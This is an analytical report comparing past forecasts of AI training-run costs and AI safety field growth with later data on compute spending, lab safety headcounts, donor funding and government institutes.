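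Others expected AI to start making money and pointed to competition between rich companies and between the United States and China. A few thought governments might set up a large public project. These arguments had little effect on the median forecast.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, computing prices and training efficiency into Cotra's model, the estimated chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. The biggest reason was the slower growth they forecast in spending.

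### When each forecast reaches 1% of output

Cotra's ceiling gives a way to compare the two forecasts over the long term. Suppose a run costs S in the first year and doubles every d years, while the economy produces Y in the first year and grows by 3% a year. The cost reaches 1% of output after t years, where

t = ln(0.01 × Y / S) / (ln 2 / d − ln 1.03)

The numerator measures how far the cost has to rise, and the denominator is how much faster the cost grows than the economy. With 3% annual growth from 2022, US output would be $28.4 trillion in 2025, and 1% of that is $284 billion. For Cotra's forecast with a two-year doubling time, t is 5.65 / 0.317, or about 18 years.

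| Forecast | Starting cost | Doubling time | Reaches 1% of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, as she described it | $1 billion in 2025 | 2 years | 2043 |
| Cotra, through $100 billion in 2040 | $1 billion in 2025 | 2.3 years | 2045 |
| Cotra, as in her model | $1 billion in 2025 | 2.5 years | 2048 |
| Superforecasters, high | $70 million in 2024 | 6.7 years | 2136 |
| Superforecasters, median | $35 million in 2024 | 8.4 years | 2193 |
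| Superforecasters, low | $10 million in 2024 | 11.2 years | 2340 |

Going by the superforecasters' median, the largest training run in 2100 would cost about $19 billion, less than 1% of the ceiling for that year. Nobody in the tournament made a forecast for 2193, and growth is unlikely to be so regular over a century and a half. Some participants doubted that a "single experiment" would still be a meaningful term in 2050, since developers might improve long-lived models gradually. But the superforecasters clearly did not expect AI training to become a major part of the economy in their lifetimes.

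### Why Lohn and Musser expected a slowdown

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years. In a 2022 report for CSET, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser asked how long the faster growth could last.

Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computing power by more than 11 each year. At that rate, if the price of computing did not change, a single training run would cost more than the entire output of the United States by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

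Developers would also run out of chips. Lohn and Musser estimated from Nvidia's sales that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year, which they thought was probably an overestimate. Even with that many chips, by the end of 2025 the trend would require one model to use all of them for three years. If there were ten times as many chips, the limit would arrive only a year later, because demand on this trend grows tenfold in just under a year.

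Another obstacle was coordinating the chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split each model across many chips and pass results between them. The 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model, for example, ran on 4,480 chips, with each copy spread over 280. At larger scales, chips could spend much of their time idle, waiting for results from other chips.

Lohn and Musser thought growth in computing might already have slowed, since GPT-3 had fallen below the trend. They expected a gradual slowdown rather than an abrupt stop, and thought future progress would come more from efficient methods than from massive increases in computing. They guessed that GPT-4 would cost about $200 million, assuming it had 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. A model with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they called very high but "well within the budgetary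 capacity of a nation-state".

### Davidson's model of rising investment

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) treats investment as both a cause and a result of AI progress. In the report, better AI earns more money or gives more impressive demonstrations, so investors pay for larger training runs, which produce better AI. Later, AI also speeds up research and the wider economy, so there is more money to invest.

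He started with AI performing less than 1% of the world's economic tasks. The market for AI chips was probably about $20 billion a year, and he guessed that companies spent $10 billion to $100 billion on the people who wrote advanced AI software. The largest training run up to July 2022 used between 0.001% and 0.01% of the computing the world's chips could do in a year, depending on which chips he counted.

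Davidson thought investment was far too low, given that AI might add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. He expected companies and governments to "wake up" to this and then invest as fast as they could. In Open Philanthropy's summary of his model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. His central scenario put that around 2034.

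The table shows his assumptions as growth per year. He gave most of them as continuous rates, which are lower numbers for the same growth. A continuous rate of 97%, for instance, multiplies spending by e<sup>0.97</sup>, or about 2.6, in a year.

| Spending on | Before "wake up" | After "wake up" |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the largest run | about 110% | 164%, later 25% |
| Hardware research | 4% | 19% |
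| Software research | 22% | 28% |

The first figure in the top row follows from Davidson's guess that spending on the largest training run would rise from about $10 million for PaLM to about $4 billion in 2030. After "wake up", this spending would grow because developers would buy more chips and use a larger share of the world's chips for one run. That share would stop rising at about 10%, so growth would then fall to 25% a year. Davidson was not consistent about how fast the share would rise. He also wrote that it would triple each year, in which case spending on the largest run would at first grow by more than 270% a year.

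Davidson based the 25% on how fast manufacturers might increase the supply of chips. He looked at the growth of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, at munitions production in the Second World War, and at the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. He took a plausible range from each and averaged the midpoints. He called his estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

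His ceiling was also higher than Cotra's. He thought the world might eventually spend 10% of its output on computing, because AI would do much of the work people are now paid for. If the largest training run used a tenth of that computing, it would cost 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion. Cotra's ceiling was 1% of US output, roughly a quarter as much.

### What the largest training runs cost

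AI companies rarely publish what they spend on a training run, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips used and how long they ran. The table shows estimates from Stanford HAI's AI Index reports and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Both organisations try to count only the cost of computing for the final run.

| Model | Developer | Year of release | Estimated cost |
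|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | $50 million (Epoch AI), $78 million (Stanford HAI) |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | 2023 | $191 million (Stanford HAI) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | $170 million (Stanford HAI) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | $490 million (Epoch AI) |

Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, though he may have included more than the final training run. Estimates also differ because they assume different prices for computing. Davidson thought large companies paid about a third of what cloud providers charged to rent the same chips.

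Cotra came closest on this measure. Her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 is about twice the estimate for Grok 4. She may have been closer than that, because her forecast included runs that companies kept private, and outsiders have had little data on the largest private models since early 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in mid-2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. In 2022, Cotra had become slightly less confident that any run would cost that much by 2025. The estimated cost rose about a hundredfold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, doubling about every nine months.

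The superforecasters' forecasts were much too low. Llama 3.1 cost nearly five times their median for 2024 and more than twice their high figure. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament. On any of the estimates above, GPT-4 cost more than the superforecasters' median for 2024, so spending had already passed their forecast before they submitted it.

In the forecasters' defence, the tournament closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT or announced GPT-4, and before Microsoft made its largest investment in the company. But about half of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was reportedly in the form of computing, and a forecaster who knew this had reason to expect a training run costing well above $35 million within five years. Some participants do not seem to have researched the subject closely. On a related question about computing prices, one team complained that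 five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that many people had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article.

The forecasters' economic argument was also wrong. Computing did get cheaper and algorithms improved, but instead of spending less, companies used the savings to train larger models, despite the shortage of text to train on.

Lohn and Musser's figure of $200 million for GPT-4 was at least twice the published estimates, though it was less than twice the true cost if that cost was well above Altman's figure of $100 million. It was still a better forecast of what large training runs would cost over the next few years than the superforecasters' $35 million.

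Lohn and Musser were right that the trend in computing power could not continue. The computing used in the largest language models has since grown four- to fivefold a year, less than half as fast as the elevenfold growth they examined. Their predictions of what would follow were less accurate. Fivefold annual growth is still very fast, developers did not have to choose between efficiency and scale, and companies, not governments, turned out to have the budgets for multibillion-dollar computing projects.

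### What AI companies spent

A training run is a small part of an AI company's budget. OpenAI's research and development costs were $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 39 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4, and exceeds Hilton's central estimate of about $13 billion for global spending on AI capabilities in 2020.

This comparison suggests that Cotra underestimated project costs other than the final training run. She expected a project's total cost to be 2 to 10 times that of the run. If that ratio applied to OpenAI's research budget, its largest run in 2025 would have cost between $1.9 billion and $9.6 billion, well above any published estimate for that year. The test is imperfect because OpenAI worked on several models and products at once. Some participants in the tournament had expected total spending on training to rise while each experiment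 stayed small, and they were at least partly right.

Spending on computing is easier to follow over time. OpenAI reportedly spent about $0.4 billion on computing and data in 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 38 times as much, which is a doubling about every seven months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. These figures include answering users' questions as well as research.

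Anthropic's computing bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, which would put it between $6 billion and $7 billion. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one data centre and part of another, so this contract alone may cost more per year than all the computing Anthropic used in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on computing in 2025, or 0.02% of world output. The total for all developers of advanced AI, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, was higher but still a small part of the world economy.

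### What technology companies spent on data centres

The largest figures in news reports are for technology companies' capital expenditure. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The plans have since grown. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon would spend about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

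These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, but leave out spending by other companies that build AI data centres. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital expenditure on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US output.

Cotra's ceiling, which she did not expect spending to pass until the 2040s, applied to a single training run rather than to all spending on AI. The run for Grok 4 cost $490 million, less than 0.002% of US output.

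Capital expenditure also cannot be added to what AI companies spend on computing. When Microsoft builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, the same computers appear in both Microsoft's capital expenditure and OpenAI's bills. The spending is also spread differently over time. If a data centre costs $40 billion and lasts five years, the builder records most of that at the start, while the tenant pays perhaps $8 billion a year plus running costs and the builder's profit.

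Much of this computing does not go to the companies trying to build AGI. Epoch AI measured computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which 12 to 16 million were probably in operation. The table uses the higher figure.

| AI developer | Computing at the end of 2025, in H100s |
|---|---|
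| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under 2 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | roughly 1.1 million |
| World total in operation | about 16 million |

The five developers together had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI had between 10% and 15%. Its figure is fairly reliable because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could use, but the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on a guess that each laboratory has about half of its parent company's computers. The rest ran smaller companies' language models, systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and software for fields such as biology and robotics.

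If the five developers also accounted for 40% of the four technology companies' capital expenditure in 2025, their share would be about $160 billion, or 0.14% of world output. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that the developers' share of new equipment equals their share of computers already running, and that all the money was for AI. It is still a better guide to how much the world invested in building AGI than the full $410 billion.

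Davidson was the only forecaster to model total investment in detail, and he was right about why it would grow. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May, which helped it pay for much more computing. But he was too cautious about the timing and speed of the growth. The large technology companies' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year, compared with the 25% he expected for computing after "wake up". He also wrote that he would be surprised by a continuously compounded rate above 40%, equivalent to 49% a year.

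Part of the difference arises because Davidson forecast the number of chips the world could make and deliberately ignored increases in their price. Chipmakers could also switch from other products to AI chips, which lets AI investment grow faster than the chip industry for a few years. But the surge began about a decade before 2034, and it is hard to say whether AI could already automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson estimated that this much work would be worth about $3 trillion a year, far more than AI companies' revenues in early 2026. Investors seem to have responded to what AI might earn later, as he thought they could.

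### Forecasts to 2030

The old forecasts give very different costs for the largest training run in 2030. The superforecasters' trend gives about $57 million, which GPT-4 may already have exceeded. Davidson expected about $4 billion, or perhaps $1 billion at the lower prices that large companies pay. Cotra's forecast gives $5.7 billion if the cost doubles every two years after 2025. If the cost keeps doubling every nine months, as it did between GPT-3 and Grok 4, it would reach about $50 billion, equal to OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026.

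Growth was still very fast in 2026. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and the company expected to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 3.2-fold in 2025. Its computing power would grow faster than its capacity, because newer chips do more calculations for the same electricity.

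OpenAI and Anthropic can grow so quickly partly because they are taking a larger share of the world's computing. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% of the total. If they quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's total supply.

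Continued quadrupling at that point would require the world to more than double its capital expenditure on AI every year, even as chips improve. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of world output. Even at the recent growth rate of 70% a year, it would reach nearly $5 trillion. Technology companies could not pay for either out of their present profits, since capital expenditure already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction.

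Other forecasters expect much slower growth. In 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI data centres would need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030. That averages less than $900 billion a year over the six years from 2025 to 2030, which is below the rate Epoch AI expected for 2026. McKinsey's estimate now looks too low unless investment levels off or falls.

AI progress would continue if spending levelled off at $1 trillion a year, because the world would still be adding new and better chips, and companies could go on training new models. But the fourfold annual growth in the leading companies' computing would probably end around 2030, unless AI had begun to speed up the whole economy, as it does in Davidson's model.

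## Forecasts of growth in AI safety, and how the field grew

Stephen McAleese made the best-documented forecast of how AI safety would grow. In September 2022 he counted about 400 people in the field and predicted that it would have 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 or 2030. By 2025 the field was somewhat larger than he had predicted. Donations have since grown faster than headcount, but neither has probably kept up with spending on AI development.

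### McAleese's model

McAleese had no headcounts for earlier years, so he estimated them from 2022 figures. He listed 18 technical groups with each one's starting year and size in 2022, and assumed that each had grown in a straight line from zero. For example, he estimated that DeepMind's safety team had 20 people and had started in 2012, which means two more people each year and ten in 2017. He added up the groups for every year since 2000 and fitted an exponential curve to the totals. The curve rose by 28% a year, which doubles the field about every 2.8 years. A similar curve for the number of organisations rose by 14% a year.

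A group that adds the same number of people every year grows by a smaller percentage each year. The total can rise exponentially only if people keep founding new groups, as they did in 2022, when six of the 18 started. Applying McAleese's rule to his own list gives about 39 researchers in 2017 and 237 in 2022, or growth of 43% a year. His 28% figure is lower because he also fitted the curve to the slow years after 2000. The list leaves out any group that had closed by 2022, so the early field may have been larger, and its growth slower, than the model implies.

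The number of years until the field has 1,000 technical researchers is

t = ln(1,000 / N) / ln(1 + g)

where N is the number in 2022 and g is the yearly growth rate.

| Researchers in 2022 | Growth per year | Years to 1,000 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28% | 6.5 | 2028 or 2029 |
| 300 | 28% | 4.9 | 2027 |
| 300 | 16% | 8.1 | 2030 |
| 300 | 10% | 12.6 | 2035 |

McAleese's date of 2028 for reaching 1,000 researchers came from the fitted curve, which put the 2022 total at only about 200, although he had counted 277 and rounded that to 300. Starting from 300, growth of 28% a year would reach 1,000 in about five years, around 2027. His other date, 2030, requires only 16% a year. He expected growth to continue at 10% to 30%, but at 10% the field would not reach 1,000 until 2035. His forecast for organisations is also later than the growth rate implies. At 14% a year, 20 organisations would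 become 40 in just over five years, but he expected the doubling in 2029 or 2030.

He gave three reasons to expect growth. First, effective altruists were giving more money, and AI was becoming valuable enough for companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind to fund safety research themselves. Second, as systems improved, it would take less imagination to believe in AGI, so more people would want to work on the problem. Third, researchers would find the work easier once the systems they could experiment on resembled the first AGI.

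The first reason looked weak within two months, when FTX collapsed. The second held up much better because ChatGPT made advanced AI familiar to the public. The third is harder to judge because nobody knows what the first AGI will look like, but researchers in 2026 could study capable agents that did not exist in 2022.

McAleese also expected the field's output to grow in proportion to its headcount, because doubling the number of authors in his model of Alignment Forum posts doubled the number of posts. The formula guarantees this result by multiplying everything by the number of authors, so the result isn't evidence that later recruits would write as much as earlier ones, or that their posts would be as useful.

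### The 2025 recount

In September 2025 McAleese counted again and found about 620 full-time equivalents at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones. Corrections, including the removal of an organisation he had listed twice, later changed these totals to 604 and 500. His earlier curve had predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025, so his initial count of 620 was 28% higher than the forecast. Growth of 28% a year from his rounded count of 300 would have given 629, close to that initial count.

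The close match is partly luck, because the two lists cover different things. The 2022 total included 80 independent researchers and students, a group missing from the 2025 list. Without those 80, the technical field grew from 197 to 620, or 47% a year. The 2025 list is also much longer, with 70 technical entries, and some of the additions already existed in 2022. Of the 489 people on the non-technical side, 123 are at organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's list. These organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

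The table gives two ways to measure growth. The first column has the original 2022 counts. The second adds up the organisations on the 2025 list that were active in 2022, using their 2025 sizes for both years. Because most organisations have grown, the second method makes the 2022 field look too large. The real growth rate therefore probably lies between the two results.

| | Counted in 2022 | 2022 field, from the 2025 list | 2025 | Growth per year |
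|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | about 400 | 620 | 15–31% |
| Non-technical | 86 | about 290 | 489 | 18–79% |
| Total | 363 | about 700 | 1,109 | 17–45% |

McAleese's new curve, which rises by 21% a year for technical researchers, has the same weakness as the second column. To keep the model simple, he gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding, so his data include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The data show about 50 people in the field in 2015, but a reader who worked in it at the time remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

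Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept going up. His estimate of the technical field in 2016 rose from under 50 people in the first model to over 100 in the second. The new assumption about sizes explains part of this increase, but organisations that he discovered late also add people to earlier years. The reader calculated that, if the pattern continued, the 2025 technical count should be 50% to 100% higher, or between 930 and 1,240, because it was missing people. The field would then already have reached the size McAleese forecast for 2028.

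People who worked at the listed organisations reported both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical researchers, while the list gave 10. He also pointed out that the list left out Chinese groups, some of which call their work AI safety, and academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that its count of 25 people was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The non-technical list included OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic. McAleese had used Google's Gemini to find organisations and then estimated their sizes from their websites, LinkedIn and published work, so errors this large are unsurprising.

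The number of trained newcomers has also grown. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many are probably students or people trying out the work, and employing them all would require the field to grow several times faster than it has so far.

### Safety staff at the leading companies

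McAleese counted 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025, and another 20 people working on governance at the last two. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column by Olson (2026), gives a much higher number. The companies would not say how many safety staff they had, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number.

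Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column reprinted in Mint, it found 373, or 3.4% of the companies' total staff of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people who protect AI systems from intruders, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, and even some who had taken part in programmes that pay outsiders to report bugs. McAleese's definition would exclude many of them. But a search of public profiles also misses people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. None of them gave its own figure,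 so their objection is hard to assess.

The safety share of staff has probably not risen since 2022. McAleese's first count included 75 safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and Anthropic had 85 at the start of that year, according to The Information, while DeepMind had between 1,000 and about 1,700. These figures put safety staff at 3.4% to 5.1% of the total. The 2026 share is at the bottom of that range, even though it uses a broader definition.

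Part of the reason is that the companies now sell more products. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic in about a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Hiring salespeople lowers the share of staff who work on safety even if the number of safety researchers stays the same.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles. It found that the safety share of published research had risen at OpenAI up to 2025, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that Anthropic published many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched. A more serious problem is that companies keep secret most of their work on making language models more capable, so their publications cannot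 show how they divide their effort.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the problem. Within a year the company had dissolved the team, and both leaders had left. When he resigned, Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

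OpenAI had promised the computing to a team that it disbanded in less than a year, so the team could not have carried out its four-year programme. OpenAI may have given some of the computing to other safety researchers.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing rose about 38-fold between 2022 and 2025. If its computing power had grown by the same factor since the promise, that fifth would have been about 0.5% of the total by the end of 2025. This is only an illustration, because chips also became cheaper and some of the computing secured by July 2023 may have been for later years. A promise of 20% of all future computing would have been worth billions of dollars a year.

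### Donations since 2022

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still the largest donor. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The largest grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

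Open Philanthropy gave $73 million in 2022 excluding community-building, and about $155 million including it. Its giving therefore grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.8 from 2022 to 2025. It expected giving to nearly triple again in 2026.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects similar figures for other donors. Manifund, an online platform where donors choose projects to support, is one of the smaller funders in the bulletin's table.

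| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
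| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The 2025 total is nearly five times the $117 million that the four main funds gave in 2022. Coefficient Giving's share rose from 62% to 72%. Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own $351 million because Manifund also counted a second fund for other catastrophic risks and for building up the field.

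Some of the money in the table appears twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants and is one of the five smaller funders. Including the money that recipients raise would cause far more double counting. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to FAR.AI, a research organisation, and three of FAR.AI's main supporters are already in the table.

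A few funders also support other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that about $30 million, or 86%, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations went to AI. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its interests, including animal welfare.

### What donors had promised and what they had paid

The 2026 column is mostly plans. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that summer forecast $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. It got this figure by doubling half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website. By November Manifund had replaced it with Longview's own target of $200 million, which Longview had since removed from its site. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million.

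The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, is the least certain entry. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its "AI resilience" programme and set out his plans in *Resilience in the age of AI*. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of programme grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list. By then it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, which also cover medical research. AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The part closest to AI safety is called AI model safety, which OpenAI describes as support for independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Much less than $250 million may therefore reach AI safety in 2026.

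Recipients can take years to spend a grant. Redwood Research's latest grant from Coefficient Giving was more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI's was $68 million over three. If recipients spent all of Coefficient Giving's commitments evenly over three years, starting in the year of the grant, they would spend about $506 million in 2026, half of what the foundation expected to commit. If they spent the commitments over two years, the figure would be about $675 million.

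Some promised funding never arrives. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the programme had gone ahead. Other promises are smaller than the headline figure suggests. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing power for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued it at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, using the price it sets for its own chips.

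AI companies' joint donations have been modest. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which set up an AI Safety Fund with other donors that October. The fund began with just over $10 million, about 0.05% of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2025. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 recipients shared more than $5 million. By late 2026 the fund seemed to be winding down.

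More money for AI safety may be coming. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice from Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to provide tens of billions of dollars in grants and investments over several years, but that too few people can find and check good projects. Coefficient Giving has reason to stress the shortage because it is recruiting, though its post about scaling up also names staff time as the main obstacle. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his weekly AI newsletter, *AI #195*, that Anthropic went public in November 2026. Employees who have promised to give away their shares may then be able to sell them, but the value of those promises will depend on the share price.

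### Governments and political campaigns

Government bodies were almost absent from the field in 2022. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research on them, began as a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. In McAleese's 2025 count it had 75 people, about two thirds of them technical, which made it one of the largest organisations in the field. In the same count, the European AI Office had 50 people and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had 10.

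These bodies also attract private money. The UK institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for research, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Adding the whole project to the donors' totals would count some of that money twice.

Almost every estimate of AI safety spending omits campaign money. In August 2025 investors and an OpenAI executive launched Leading the Future, an American political committee with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no donations in the third quarter of 2026, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign funding. Spending by these pro-safety committees could affect which safety laws pass, so it arguably belongs under non-technical AI safety. However, the 2022 totals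 include nothing comparable, so adding it to later totals would exaggerate the growth in research.

### The demand for a third of research budgets

In their 2023 paper on managing extreme AI risks, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which was far more than donors could supply.

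OpenAI's research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025. A third of that for safety would have been about $6.4 billion, 11 times what all the donors in Manifund's table gave that year. If the four companies in Olson's column applied the same one-third share to staff, they would need about 3,700 safety employees, ten times as many as Glass.ai found.

The demand covers more than catastrophic risk, since "ethical use" could include work on bias and privacy. A company might even count the training that makes its chatbot polite and reliable. By that definition, companies may be closer to a third than they appear from headcounts, but they don't publish the budgets needed to check. A company could also meet the target by relabelling existing work. Spending a third well would be harder, since a safety team that suddenly had ten times the money would need people to direct the experiments.

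### Research done by AI systems

Headcounts miss the work that AI systems do. If a researcher with AI assistants produces as much as three people did before, a field can triple its output without hiring anyone. Capabilities researchers benefit too, so safety's share of the work changes only if the assistants help one field more. If assistants tripled the output of capabilities researchers but only doubled that of safety researchers, safety's output would fall by a third relative to capabilities, even if both fields kept the same number of people.

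There is some reason to worry about such a difference. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, underperforms on safety research tasks. AI systems may also be better suited to capabilities research, because its results are often easy to score, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a future system will stay under control. Safety organisations without much computing power would benefit less, which may be one reason Coefficient Giving now encourages grant recipients to ask for larger computing budgets.

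### Safety's share from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the roughly 400 people working on AI safety equalled between 18% and 27% of the staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 the field had between 1,100 and 1,900 people, equal to between 10% and 17% of the 11,000 employees at four leading AI companies. The estimate of 1,100 assumes no growth since McAleese's 2025 count, while the estimate of 1,900 adds a year of growth at 45% and uses Glass.ai's count for the companies.

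By this measure, safety's relative size fell by between 6% and nearly two thirds. The comparison is a little unfair to safety, because the 2026 total includes many more sales staff and xAI, which did not exist in 2022. Paper counts suggest a better result for safety, whose share of papers at leading conferences rose by about a third between 2022 and 2025 in the broad *Brainrot* count. The number of people working on safety has therefore roughly kept pace with AI research in general, but not with frontier companies.

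In its figures for money, the table compares safety only with companies trying to build AGI. The 2022 range for safety is $150 million to $232 million. The lower figure is McAleese's, and the higher figure also includes Open Philanthropy's community-building grants.

| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $0.15–0.23 billion | about $0.8 billion | $0.9–2.6 billion |
| Building AGI | about $4 billion | $23–160 billion | $65–290 billion |
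| Dollars on building AGI per dollar on safety | 17–27 | 28–190 | 25–310 |

The 2025 safety figure is the sum of the $566 million from donors, $224 million for 373 company staff at $600,000 each, and about $40 million for 135 government staff at $300,000 each. The low estimate for 2026 assumes that Coefficient Giving's commitments are spread over three years and that other donors give the same as in 2025. The high estimate assumes that every donor gives as planned, and it triples the cost of company staff to allow for heavy use of computing.

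The lower figures for building AGI cover only computing at OpenAI and Anthropic. For 2026 they consist of OpenAI's planned $50 billion and the $15 billion a year that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI. The higher figures are 40% of capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the same rough share used earlier for the five leading developers. Both sets of figures include computing used to answer customers' questions, so they overstate the growth of research.

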